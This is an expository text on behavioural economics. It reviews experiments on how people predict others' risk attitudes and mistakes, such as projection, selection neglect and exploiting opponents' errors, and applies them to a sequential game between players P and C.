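Hsee and Weber (1997), in *A Fundamental Prediction Error*, found that people expect others to take more risks than they would take themselves. In the study, 99 students at the University of Chicago made seven imaginary choices between a coin toss for $2,000 or nothing and a sure amount ranging from $400 to $1,600. The students also predicted the choices of someone "somewhere in the U.S." who was like most American college students. Another set of questions divided all the amounts by 20.

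Hsee and Weber (1999), in *Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions*, give the average results. We can convert these into the sure amount at which a student would stop preferring the coin toss, and then into an approximate r:

| Coin toss | Own switching point | Predicted for others | Own r | Predicted r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 or nothing | $600 | $790 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
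| $100 or nothing | $44 | $51 | 0.15 | −0.03 |

In both rows, the students predicted that others' r would be about 0.18 lower than their own. They also expected others to be bolder when the choice was between a sure loss and a coin toss that would bring either a larger loss or no loss.

Hsee and Weber's explanation is that people dread risk themselves but find it hard to imagine a stranger's dread. Their prediction therefore falls between their own attitude and risk neutrality:

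$$\text{predicted attitude} = w \times \text{own attitude} + (1-w) \times \text{risk neutrality}$$

The weight w is smaller when the other person is harder to picture. In the $2,000 questions, w is about 0.5. In the $100 questions, the average prediction was slightly beyond risk neutrality, so no w between 0 and 1 fits exactly, although a small overshoot could be due to chance.

These students were cautious on average in all the questions, so we can't tell from the results whether people think others are bolder or closer to risk-neutral. Separating the two requires choices in which most people seek risk. Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), in *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk*, compared predictions with actual choices in four studies. People underestimated others' risk aversion where those others were risk-averse, and their risk-seeking where they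 sought risk. This supports the view that people think others are closer to neutral.

*Reference-Point Theory* describes a similar pattern among individuals, in which risk-averse people think others are less risk-averse than themselves and risk-seekers think others are less risk-seeking. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, because both beliefs can be correct. Most people are more cautious than someone with an r of −0.5 and bolder than someone with an r of 1, at least by laboratory standards.

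### Strangers, neighbours and foreigners

The difference between people's own choices and the choices they predict for others depends on who the others are. In a second study, Hsee and Weber approached 159 students in a college dining hall. Some predicted the choices of other students in the United States, some predicted the choices of other students on campus, and the rest predicted the choices of whoever was sitting closest. The students expected the first two groups to take more risks than they did themselves, by about the same amount, but did not expect this of the person sitting nearby.

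A third study, with 141 students at Ohio State University, offered $50 for a perfect set of predictions. The students still expected an average student on campus to be bolder than people reported being, but they again expected no such difference in the person next to them.

They may have assumed that their neighbour was like them, which would remove the average difference even if they could not tell a cautious neighbour from an incautious one. The results for abstract strangers are more relevant to P, who often plays against an anonymous opponent.

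National stereotypes can matter too. The 1999 paper also includes 110 students in Shanghai. The table gives averages over gains and losses on an index from 1 (most cautious) to 8 (boldest), where 4.5 is neutral:

| | Own choices | Predicted for Americans | Predicted for Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago students | 3.41 | 4.19 | 3.65 |
| Shanghai students | 4.23 | 5.03 | 4.28 |

The Chinese students were bolder than the Americans, though both groups thought the opposite. The Shanghai students predicted their compatriots almost perfectly on average, so people don't always expect strangers from their own country to be bolder than themselves. But the average Shanghai student was already close to risk-neutral, which left little room for predictions to shift toward neutrality.

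### Newer evidence

With real money at stake, the direction of the prediction error can depend on the order of the questions. Li, Rohde and Wakker (2017), in *Improving one's choices by putting oneself in others' shoes*, offered 115 students in Rotterdam a choice between a sure €5 and a 25% chance of €20, which are worth the same on average. The students also predicted which option another participant would take, and could win €15 for being right.

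| | Chose the sure €5 | Predicted that the other would |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice first | 59% | 52% |
| Prediction first | 67% | 72% |

Students who chose first predicted that others would be slightly bolder than they were themselves, while those who predicted first expected others to be slightly more cautious. The two groups' predictions differed by 20 percentage points (p = 0.03).

About 63% of all the students took the sure €5, and about 62% predicted that the other person would take it. The predictions look accurate as a group, but the students were not using the best method. Each had to name one option, so a student who knew how many took the sure €5 should always have predicted it, and would have been right 63% of the time. Since the students knew nothing about the particular person, we should expect their predictions to be right only about 53% of the time.

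A recent experiment also found that people expect strangers to be bolder than themselves, but the evidence is weak. In *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others*, Seon and Chung (2025) asked 43 participants to predict how two partners would gamble. In their first predictions, before they knew anything about the partners, participants expected more risk-taking than their own earlier choices implied (p = 0.0495). Seon and Chung had made one partner cautious and the other bold. Participants learned the difference from feedback and could still tell the partners apart after it stopped. A P who had watched C choose between several lotteries might therefore predict C's choice well, but in a single game P has no such record.

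In the largest of these recent experiments, the predictions had almost no error on average. In September 2025, 300 Americans in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) decided how much to wager on each of two gambles and then predicted the other participants' average wager. The first gamble had a 35% chance of tripling the wager, and the second had a 50% chance of multiplying it by 2.5. Otherwise, participants lost the wager.

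| | Average wager | Average prediction | Rise in prediction for each extra token wagered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble, out of 100 tokens | 31.0 | 33.2 | 0.33 |
| Second gamble, out of 200 tokens | 85.1 | 84.0 | 0.36 |

On average, these participants underestimated other people's caution only slightly, if at all. Unlike Hsee and Weber's students, they made their own choices for real money, and they predicted a group average rather than the choices of one imagined person. Either difference might explain why their predictions were more accurate.

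### Projecting one's own attitude

The last column of the table shows that participants projected their own attitudes onto others. Someone who wagered 30 tokens more than average on the first gamble typically predicted that everyone else would wager about 10 tokens more. People's choices are a noisy measure of their attitudes, which makes this relationship look weaker than it is. After correcting for the noise, He and colleagues put the two figures at 0.40 and 0.43.

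Hsee and Weber had found the same tendency in their dining-hall study. The correlation between students' own attitudes and those they predicted for abstract others was 0.37 for gains and 0.70 for losses.

Some projection is reasonable if you know nothing about how other people gamble, because your own preference is a sample of one. But the true average was the same for all 300 participants, so two different predictions couldn't both be right. Predictions for the first gamble averaged 33 tokens, with a standard deviation of 22, and differences in the participants' own wagers account for about a fifth of the variance.

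This is a problem for P even if people's errors cancel out on average, because P has to act on P's own forecast and doesn't benefit from other people's errors in the opposite direction.

People also project their own attitudes onto machines, which may help explain why participants in the marble-drop experiments thought the computer was cautious or bold. In an earlier experiment by He and colleagues, participants predicted the wagers of GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, and projected about as strongly. But their average prediction was much worse. For the first gamble, it was 36 tokens, when the model wagered about 12.

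### Relying on another player's good sense

Lotteries have known odds, but when C chooses between a sure 3 and the gamble, the odds depend on what P will do. C may therefore play safe because C is risk-averse or because C doubts that P will make the move C needs.

*Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?* (Beard and Beil, 1994) examined this doubt in a two-player game, run with several sets of payoffs. The first player could take a safe payment or let the second player choose between an outcome that was better for both of them and one that was worse for both. First players were often unwilling to rely on the second player, although almost every second player made the choice that paid them more.

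To see how much of this caution could be risk aversion, suppose, as an illustration matching C's choice, that the safe payment is 3 marbles and that relying on the second player brings 6 or 1. The second player also does better when the first gets 6. A first player who knows that the second is 95% reliable should take the 3 only if their own risk aversion, r, is above about 3.6, which is ten times the laboratory average. A first player who takes the 3 therefore almost certainly thinks the second player is less than 95% reliable.

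The conclusion depends on the size of the safe payment. If that payment were 5.5 marbles, a first player would need to be 90% sure of getting the 6 at r = 0, 93% at r = 0.5 and slightly over 95% at r = 1. Either ordinary risk aversion or a very small doubt could then explain a refusal to rely on someone who is 95% reliable.

First players who accept a lottery with odds equal to the second players' actual reliability, but won't rely on a person, either underestimate that person's reliability or dislike depending on someone else. Announcing the odds would separate these two explanations, as it would in the centipede game.

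C has more reason to doubt P in Reny's Game 1 than the first players had to doubt the second players in Beard and Beil's experiment, because P loses a marble by leaving C the 6. If people hesitate to rely on someone whose interests match their own, many will hesitate to rely on P's generosity.

### The choice between 3 and a gamble on 1 or 6

Suppose P thinks that C is confused and that C considers both of P's last moves equally likely. C then gambles if C's r is below 0.48. The Chicago students' predictions would underestimate other people's r by 0.18 if the students' own choices were typical. If P underestimates C's r by the same amount, P predicts C's move wrongly whenever C's r is between 0.48 and 0.66. For example, if C's r is 0.6, P estimates it as 0.42 and expects C to gamble, when C is going to take the 3. If P passes for that reason, P gets 1 marble instead of 2.

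The effect of projection depends on P's own r. Suppose P's estimate of C's r starts at the laboratory average of 0.33 and moves 35% of the way towards P's own r, roughly as far as participants in He and colleagues' experiment moved their predicted wagers. A P with r = 0 expects C's r to be 0.21 and predicts the gamble. A P with r = 1 expects 0.56 and predicts that C will take the 3. The prediction changes when P's own r is about 0.76. A very cautious P therefore has two reasons to stop, because P dislikes the risk of ending up with 1 marble and also thinks that risk is greater than a bolder P would.

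A bias towards even odds makes a mistake more likely when few people would gamble. Suppose 25% of Cs would gamble, and P's estimate is halfway between the truth and 50%, at 37.5%. A risk-neutral P needs only 33% to pass, so P passes and gets 1.75 marbles on average instead of a sure 2. A P with r = 0.5 needs 41% and still correctly stops. At r = 1 the threshold is exactly 50%, so P needs to know only whether most people would gamble, which Huck and Weizsäcker's participants usually judged correctly.

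Even if P knew C's r exactly, P couldn't predict C's choice without knowing how likely C thought the 6 was. C gambles only if C thinks the chance of the 6 is at least 47% when r = 0.33, or 43% when r = 0.15. Mistaking one r for the other therefore matters only if C's estimate is between 43% and 47%. But if P thinks C puts the chance at 50% when C actually puts it at 30%, P will wrongly predict a gamble with either r.

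## Deviations as signs of an error-prone player

If C's first move was a mistake, P needs to know how likely C is to make another. Some people make more mistakes than others, and a player who has just made one is more likely to be error-prone. Theories that treat a deviation as a slip instead let P expect sensible choices from then on. *Off-Path Beliefs* (Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler, 2026) quotes the textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, which calls such a slip a mistake "unlikely to occur again".

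This is hard to test in Reny's game or the centipede game, where a surprising move may be generous, ambitious or bold. Gonçalves and colleagues therefore designed a task in which a deviation has almost no sensible explanation.

### A box, then a ball

In the first of two online experiments, 225 people in the United Kingdom chose between balls marked with sums of money, such as £0.95 and £1.05. At the end, the computer selected one round at random and paid each participant the sum on the ball they had chosen in that round. A participant who wanted more money therefore had no reason to choose the smaller sum.

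After nine of these single choices, each participant played 27 rounds with two stages. They saw two boxes with two balls in each, chose a box, and then chose a ball from it. Picking the box that doesn't hold the ball with the largest sum is an off-path move. No other player gains or loses anything, so neither generosity nor a forecast of someone else's move can explain it. The choice of box involves no lottery either, unless participants doubt their own next choice.

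A separate group of 225 predictors estimated how likely a participant was to choose each ball and each box. They also estimated how likely each ball was to be chosen after a given box, even a box they thought nobody would choose. More accurate predictions raised their chance of winning a fixed £3 bonus. Under expected-utility theory, this rule gives risk-averse people no reason to report less extreme beliefs than they hold, unlike the rule Wang used in the centipede game.

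| | Actual | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller sum in a single choice | 2.37% | 14.17% |
| Off-path choice of box | 5.73% | 16.96% |
| Smaller sum after an on-path choice of box | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| Smaller sum after an off-path choice of box | 12.7% | 18.5% |

Participants who had just picked the wrong box were over 10 percentage points more likely to pick the wrong ball than participants making a single choice. Mistakes therefore tend to recur. But about 87% of choices after an off-path move were correct, so anyone who had to bet on one ball should still have bet on the larger sum.

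The increase also depended on how much the participant had given up. Gonçalves and colleagues estimated, using a linear model, that choosing a box whose best ball was worth 10 pence less raised the chance of a later mistake by about 2.5 percentage points, and that choosing one whose best ball was worth £1 less raised it by about 23 points.

### Careful and careless players

People who pick the wrong box may already be more prone to mistakes, so they could choose worse afterwards even if picking it had no effect on them. This is called a selection effect.

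Suppose 90% of players are careful and make a mistake in 1% of their choices, while the other 10% are careless and make one in 20%. Before seeing anyone play, we should expect mistakes in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% of choices. Now a player makes one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this player is careless is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.20}{0.1 \times 0.20 + 0.9 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.020}{0.029} \approx 69\%$$

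The chance that the same player's next choice is a mistake is therefore 0.69 × 20% + 0.31 × 1%, or about 14%. One mistake has raised our forecast from 2.9% to 14%, although no player has become more careless. A correct first choice lowers the forecast only slightly, to 2.6%, because most players are careful and nearly everyone chooses correctly.

Costly mistakes are stronger evidence of carelessness than minor ones because careful players hardly ever make them. If 10% of players are careless, and careless players make a particular costly mistake 15% of the time while careful ones make it 0.1% of the time, a player who makes it is 94% likely to be careless.

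The participants did differ in how prone they were to error. Most never picked a smaller sum. Those who made more mistakes in the single choices later picked the wrong box (correlation 0.64) and the wrong ball (0.71) more often. A moment's distraction could cause two mistakes in the same round, but it would not explain why mistakes in the first part of the experiment predicted mistakes in the second. Some colleagues had suggested to Gonçalves et al. that people who noticed a mistake might become more alert. If so, the selection effect outweighed this.

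### How little the predictors learned

The predictors thought an off-path move raised the chance of a later mistake by 4.3 percentage points, but the true increase was 10.3. Gonçalves and colleagues measured how much the predictors learned by comparing their changes in belief with the changes that the actual choices justified. By this measure, the predictors used about one ninth of the information in the choice of box.

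In the example above, the first mistake multiplies the odds of a second by 5.5. An observer who uses one ninth of that information, on a logarithmic scale, multiplies the odds by 1.2, so their forecast rises from 2.9% to 3.5% instead of 14%. Gonçalves and colleagues call this selection neglect, the failure to allow for how people came to be in a sample.

The predictors still expected more mistakes after an off-path move than participants made, 18.5% against 12.7%. They had initially underestimated other people's reliability, much like the first players in Beard and Beil's experiment, and they raised their estimates of further mistakes too little after an off-path move. These two errors have opposite effects and, on the straight-line estimates, cancel out when the off-path box costs the participant about 70 pence. After costlier moves, predictors expect too few further mistakes.

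Of 225 predictors, 29 gave every off-path move a probability of zero, and Gonçalves and colleagues call this group perfection believers. When asked to suppose that someone had made such a move, perfection believers predicted no more mistakes than before. P would reason the same way if P treated b as a pure slip. The predictors who reacted most were those whose estimates of the chance of an off-path move averaged 20–30%. They raised their predicted rate of later mistakes by about 8 percentage points.

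Some perfection believers may be firmly convinced that people are rational, while others may have entered zeros to save effort. Predictors who took longer to answer generally expected more mistakes, and Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that people assume perfect play before they think about it. If so, a P who decides quickly is more likely to treat b as a slip than a P who considers who would play it.

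### Caution about one's own mistakes

The payoffs from the balls are certain, so predictors had no reason to think about anyone's attitude to risk. The experiment therefore tests whether people read a surprising move as a mistake, but it can't show whether they read it as a sign of caution or boldness.

One result does involve a kind of caution. Participants made more off-path moves when the off-path box had the higher minimum, and the predictors expected them to. Suppose one box holds £0.45 and £1.65 and the other £0.95 and £1.55. A participant who is sure of picking the better ball should choose the first box. Someone who worries about picking the wrong ball might choose the second, giving up 10 pence to be 50 pence better off after a mistake.

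At r = 0, this precaution makes sense only for someone at least 17% likely to pick the wrong ball. That threshold falls to about 12% at r = 0.5 and 8% at r = 1. In the single choices, no pair of balls produced mistakes more than 4.44% of the time, so ordinary risk aversion doesn't justify the precaution for a typical participant. It might for a careless participant who knows they are prone to mistakes. Their off-path move would then be deliberate, but an observer should still expect more mistakes from them.

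### Giving up a sure win

The predictors could not exploit anyone else's mistakes. In *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, Rampal (2020) let experienced players choose between a sure win and a larger prize available only if the opponent made a mistake.

Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from an imaginary box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second mover can always win by removing four minus the number the first mover just removed. This leaves five items after the first pair of moves and one after the second pair, which the first mover has to take.

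Before the game, each player says whether they want to go first or second, and the computer follows one player's choice at random. Winning as first mover pays 500 units, winning as second mover pays 200 and losing pays 50, with 60 units worth a dollar. A player who knows the winning method can get 200 for certain by going second, or try for 500 by going first and hope that the opponent doesn't know the method.

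At r = 0, going first is worthwhile if the probability that the opponent makes a mistake is at least one third. The required probability rises to 46% at r = 0.5 and 60% at r = 1.

Of 154 participants at Ohio State University, 74 first played 12 rounds among themselves. In their first round, 78% asked to go first, but by the twelfth only 3% did, and most had stopped making mistakes as second mover. Rampal then mixed them with 80 novices for eight rounds and told all players whether each opponent was experienced.

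In another experiment, with 13 items and 102 new participants, the 48 experienced players had to judge the opponent for themselves. At the start of each round, everyone played a similar game against a computer that never made mistakes. Experienced players then saw how their next opponent had done. A loss was a clear sign of weakness, since a player could guarantee a win against the computer by choosing to go second. Losing on purpose to look weak would have cost 450 units, more than a player could gain from it later.

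An earlier draft, *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (2016), gives the share of experienced players who asked to go first in each round after novices joined:

| Mixed round | Told that opponent was a novice | Told that opponent was experienced | Saw opponent lose to the computer | Saw opponent beat the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 8% | 40% | 39% |
| 2 | 24% | 3% | 62% | 26% |
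| 3 | 31% | 6% | 37% | 21% |
| 4 | 17% | 0% | 41% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 0% | 36% | 11% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 12% |

Both signals made experienced players more willing to give up the sure win. When Rampal gave them the information directly, the difference was clear in each of the first four rounds. When they had to infer it, the difference was clear across all six rounds combined, but only in the second and fifth when each round was taken separately. The players who had done best against the computer during training responded most to an opponent's loss.

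Generosity can't easily explain these choices because only one player can win. In the nine-item game, experienced players who went first won all 15 games in which the opponent's mistake gave them the chance. In the longer game, they won 24 of 27 such games.

Players in the second experiment also guessed whether each opponent was a novice. They were right 45% of the time after seeing only whether the opponent had asked to go first against the computer, and 62% after seeing the whole game. So they learned something from the opponent's moves.

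### Did the gamble pay?

In the first two mixed rounds of the nine-item game, experienced players who went first against a novice earned 216 units on average, compared with 194 for those who went second. The difference could easily be due to chance. An average of 216 means the first movers won about 37% of the time, which is enough at r = 0 but not at r = 0.5. Novices learned so quickly that the first movers' win rate fell to about 13% in the next two rounds.

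In the longer game, first movers won about 32% of the time against opponents who had lost to the computer. These first movers earned 193 units on average, and second movers earned 188. A risk-neutral player would hardly have cared which position they got, while a player with r = 0.5 should have gone second.

Experienced players who went first may therefore have been fairly tolerant of risk, or they may have overestimated how often novices would make mistakes, as Gonçalves and colleagues' predictors did. We can't tell which from their choices. Rampal adds that the experienced players had made the same mistakes a few minutes earlier, which may have helped them see an opportunity that an expert who has forgotten being a beginner might miss.

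Rampal measured attitudes to risk by giving the experienced players in the second experiment 20 choices between a sure amount and a coin toss that could bring a gain or a loss. Risk aversion did not reliably predict who would give up the sure win. The estimate was 0.14 with a standard error of 0.53, and in the 2016 draft it had the same size but the opposite sign. With data from only 47 people, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect.

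Players who gave more weight to losses than to equal gains asked to go first less often. Rampal suggests that they thought of the 200 as already theirs, so that ending up with 50 felt like losing 150. A P who thinks of the 2 marbles in Reny's game as already theirs would be more reluctant to pass than we would predict from their r.

All these measurements concern the player who decides whether to exploit a weak opponent. Once the order of moves is settled, the opponent never chooses between a safe amount and a gamble, because any number of items they choose is either a winning move or a mistake. Rampal's study shows that people act on signs of poor reasoning, but it leaves open whether they also take those signs as evidence of a taste for risk.

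### A careless C facing the 3 and the gamble

With balls, a mistake always leads to the smaller sum. When C chooses between a sure 3 and a gamble on 1 or 6, either choice can be a mistake. Gambling is a mistake if C expects P to take the 4, and taking the 3 is a mistake if C gave up 4 to pursue the 6.

| How often C picks the option C meant to reject | Chance of a gamble if C meant to take the 3 | Chance of a gamble if C meant to gamble |
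|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 100% |
| 13% of the time | 13% | 87% |
| 35% of the time | 35% | 65% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |

Carelessness moves both forecasts towards 50%. It makes a C who meant to play safe look bolder and a C who meant to gamble look more cautious, whereas a real taste for risk only makes the gamble more attractive. If P takes b as a sign of carelessness, P should therefore be less sure of either forecast, and should not assume that C is now more likely to gamble regardless of what C intended.

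In tests of risk aversion, carelessness can also look like an attitude to risk. Someone who fills in Holt and Laury's menu at random picks the safer lottery five times out of ten on average. Five safe choices correspond to an r between 0.15 and 0.41, a range that includes the laboratory average. If C thinks P's two last moves are equally likely, a P who trusted that measurement would predict that C will gamble, when C is in fact choosing at random.

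If P believes that C meant to take the 3, passing is worthwhile only if C is careless enough to gamble at least 33% of the time when P's r is 0, or 41% when it is 0.5. The 12.7% rate of later mistakes in the box experiment is far below both figures. People may well make more mistakes in Reny's game, which is harder than comparing two sums of money, but P needs evidence that C is much less reliable than the people in that experiment before giving up 2 marbles. If P's r is above 1, even a C who chooses at random isn't likely enough to gamble to make passing worthwhile.

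If C expected P to stop, C gave up three marbles by playing b in Game 1 but only one in Game 2. The move is therefore a stronger sign of carelessness in Game 1, and a C who meant to take the 3 is more likely to gamble by mistake there. Forward induction also predicts more gambling in Game 1, but because C must have had a good plan. More passing in Game 1 than in Game 2 could come from either inference. The marble-drop instructions ruled out carelessness in the computer, but it remains possible in a game between people. Asking P how likely C is to gamble would help separate the two inferences, because carelessness alone can't raise that probability above 50%, while a deliberate plan can raise it to 100%.

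### Players who can't see far ahead

Mistakes can also become rarer as a game goes on. In Rampal's nine-item game, novices in their first four rounds made mistakes 21% of the time with eight items left and 24% with seven. The rate fell to 6% with four left and to zero with two. The novices had trouble seeing where a move would lead when the end was far away.

C's first move in Reny's game comes three moves before the end, while C's choice between the 3 and the gamble comes only one move before it. A C who couldn't foresee the consequences of b may later see that P will take the 4. In that case C takes the 3 and P should stop, just as if b had been a slip. A first move caused by shortsightedness is therefore less worrying than one caused by carelessness, which can last to the end.

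*Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) models players who see only a certain number of moves ahead and don't know how far their opponents can see. In applying the model to the experiments, Rampal assumes that a player who can't see past a move values it at the midpoint between the best and worst payoffs that could follow. The model fitted better than a standard model of steps of reasoning and a model of payoff-dependent errors, though only narrowly better than the error model in the nine-item game.

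The same rule can be applied to Reny's game. If C sees nothing beyond the current move, C values b at 3.5 marbles, halfway between 1 and 6. C therefore stops in Game 1, where stopping gives 4 marbles, and plays on in Game 2, where stopping gives 2. If P passes, C still can't see P's last move and also values the gamble at 3.5, so C gambles.

If C applies the rule to utilities instead of marbles, C gambles only when r is below 0.48, like the "confused" C discussed earlier. A C who can see just one move further also plays on in Game 2, but then takes the 3 at any r, because C can by then see P's last move. To predict a short-sighted C's choice, P must first judge whether C can see that last move, and needs to estimate C's attitude to risk only if C can't.
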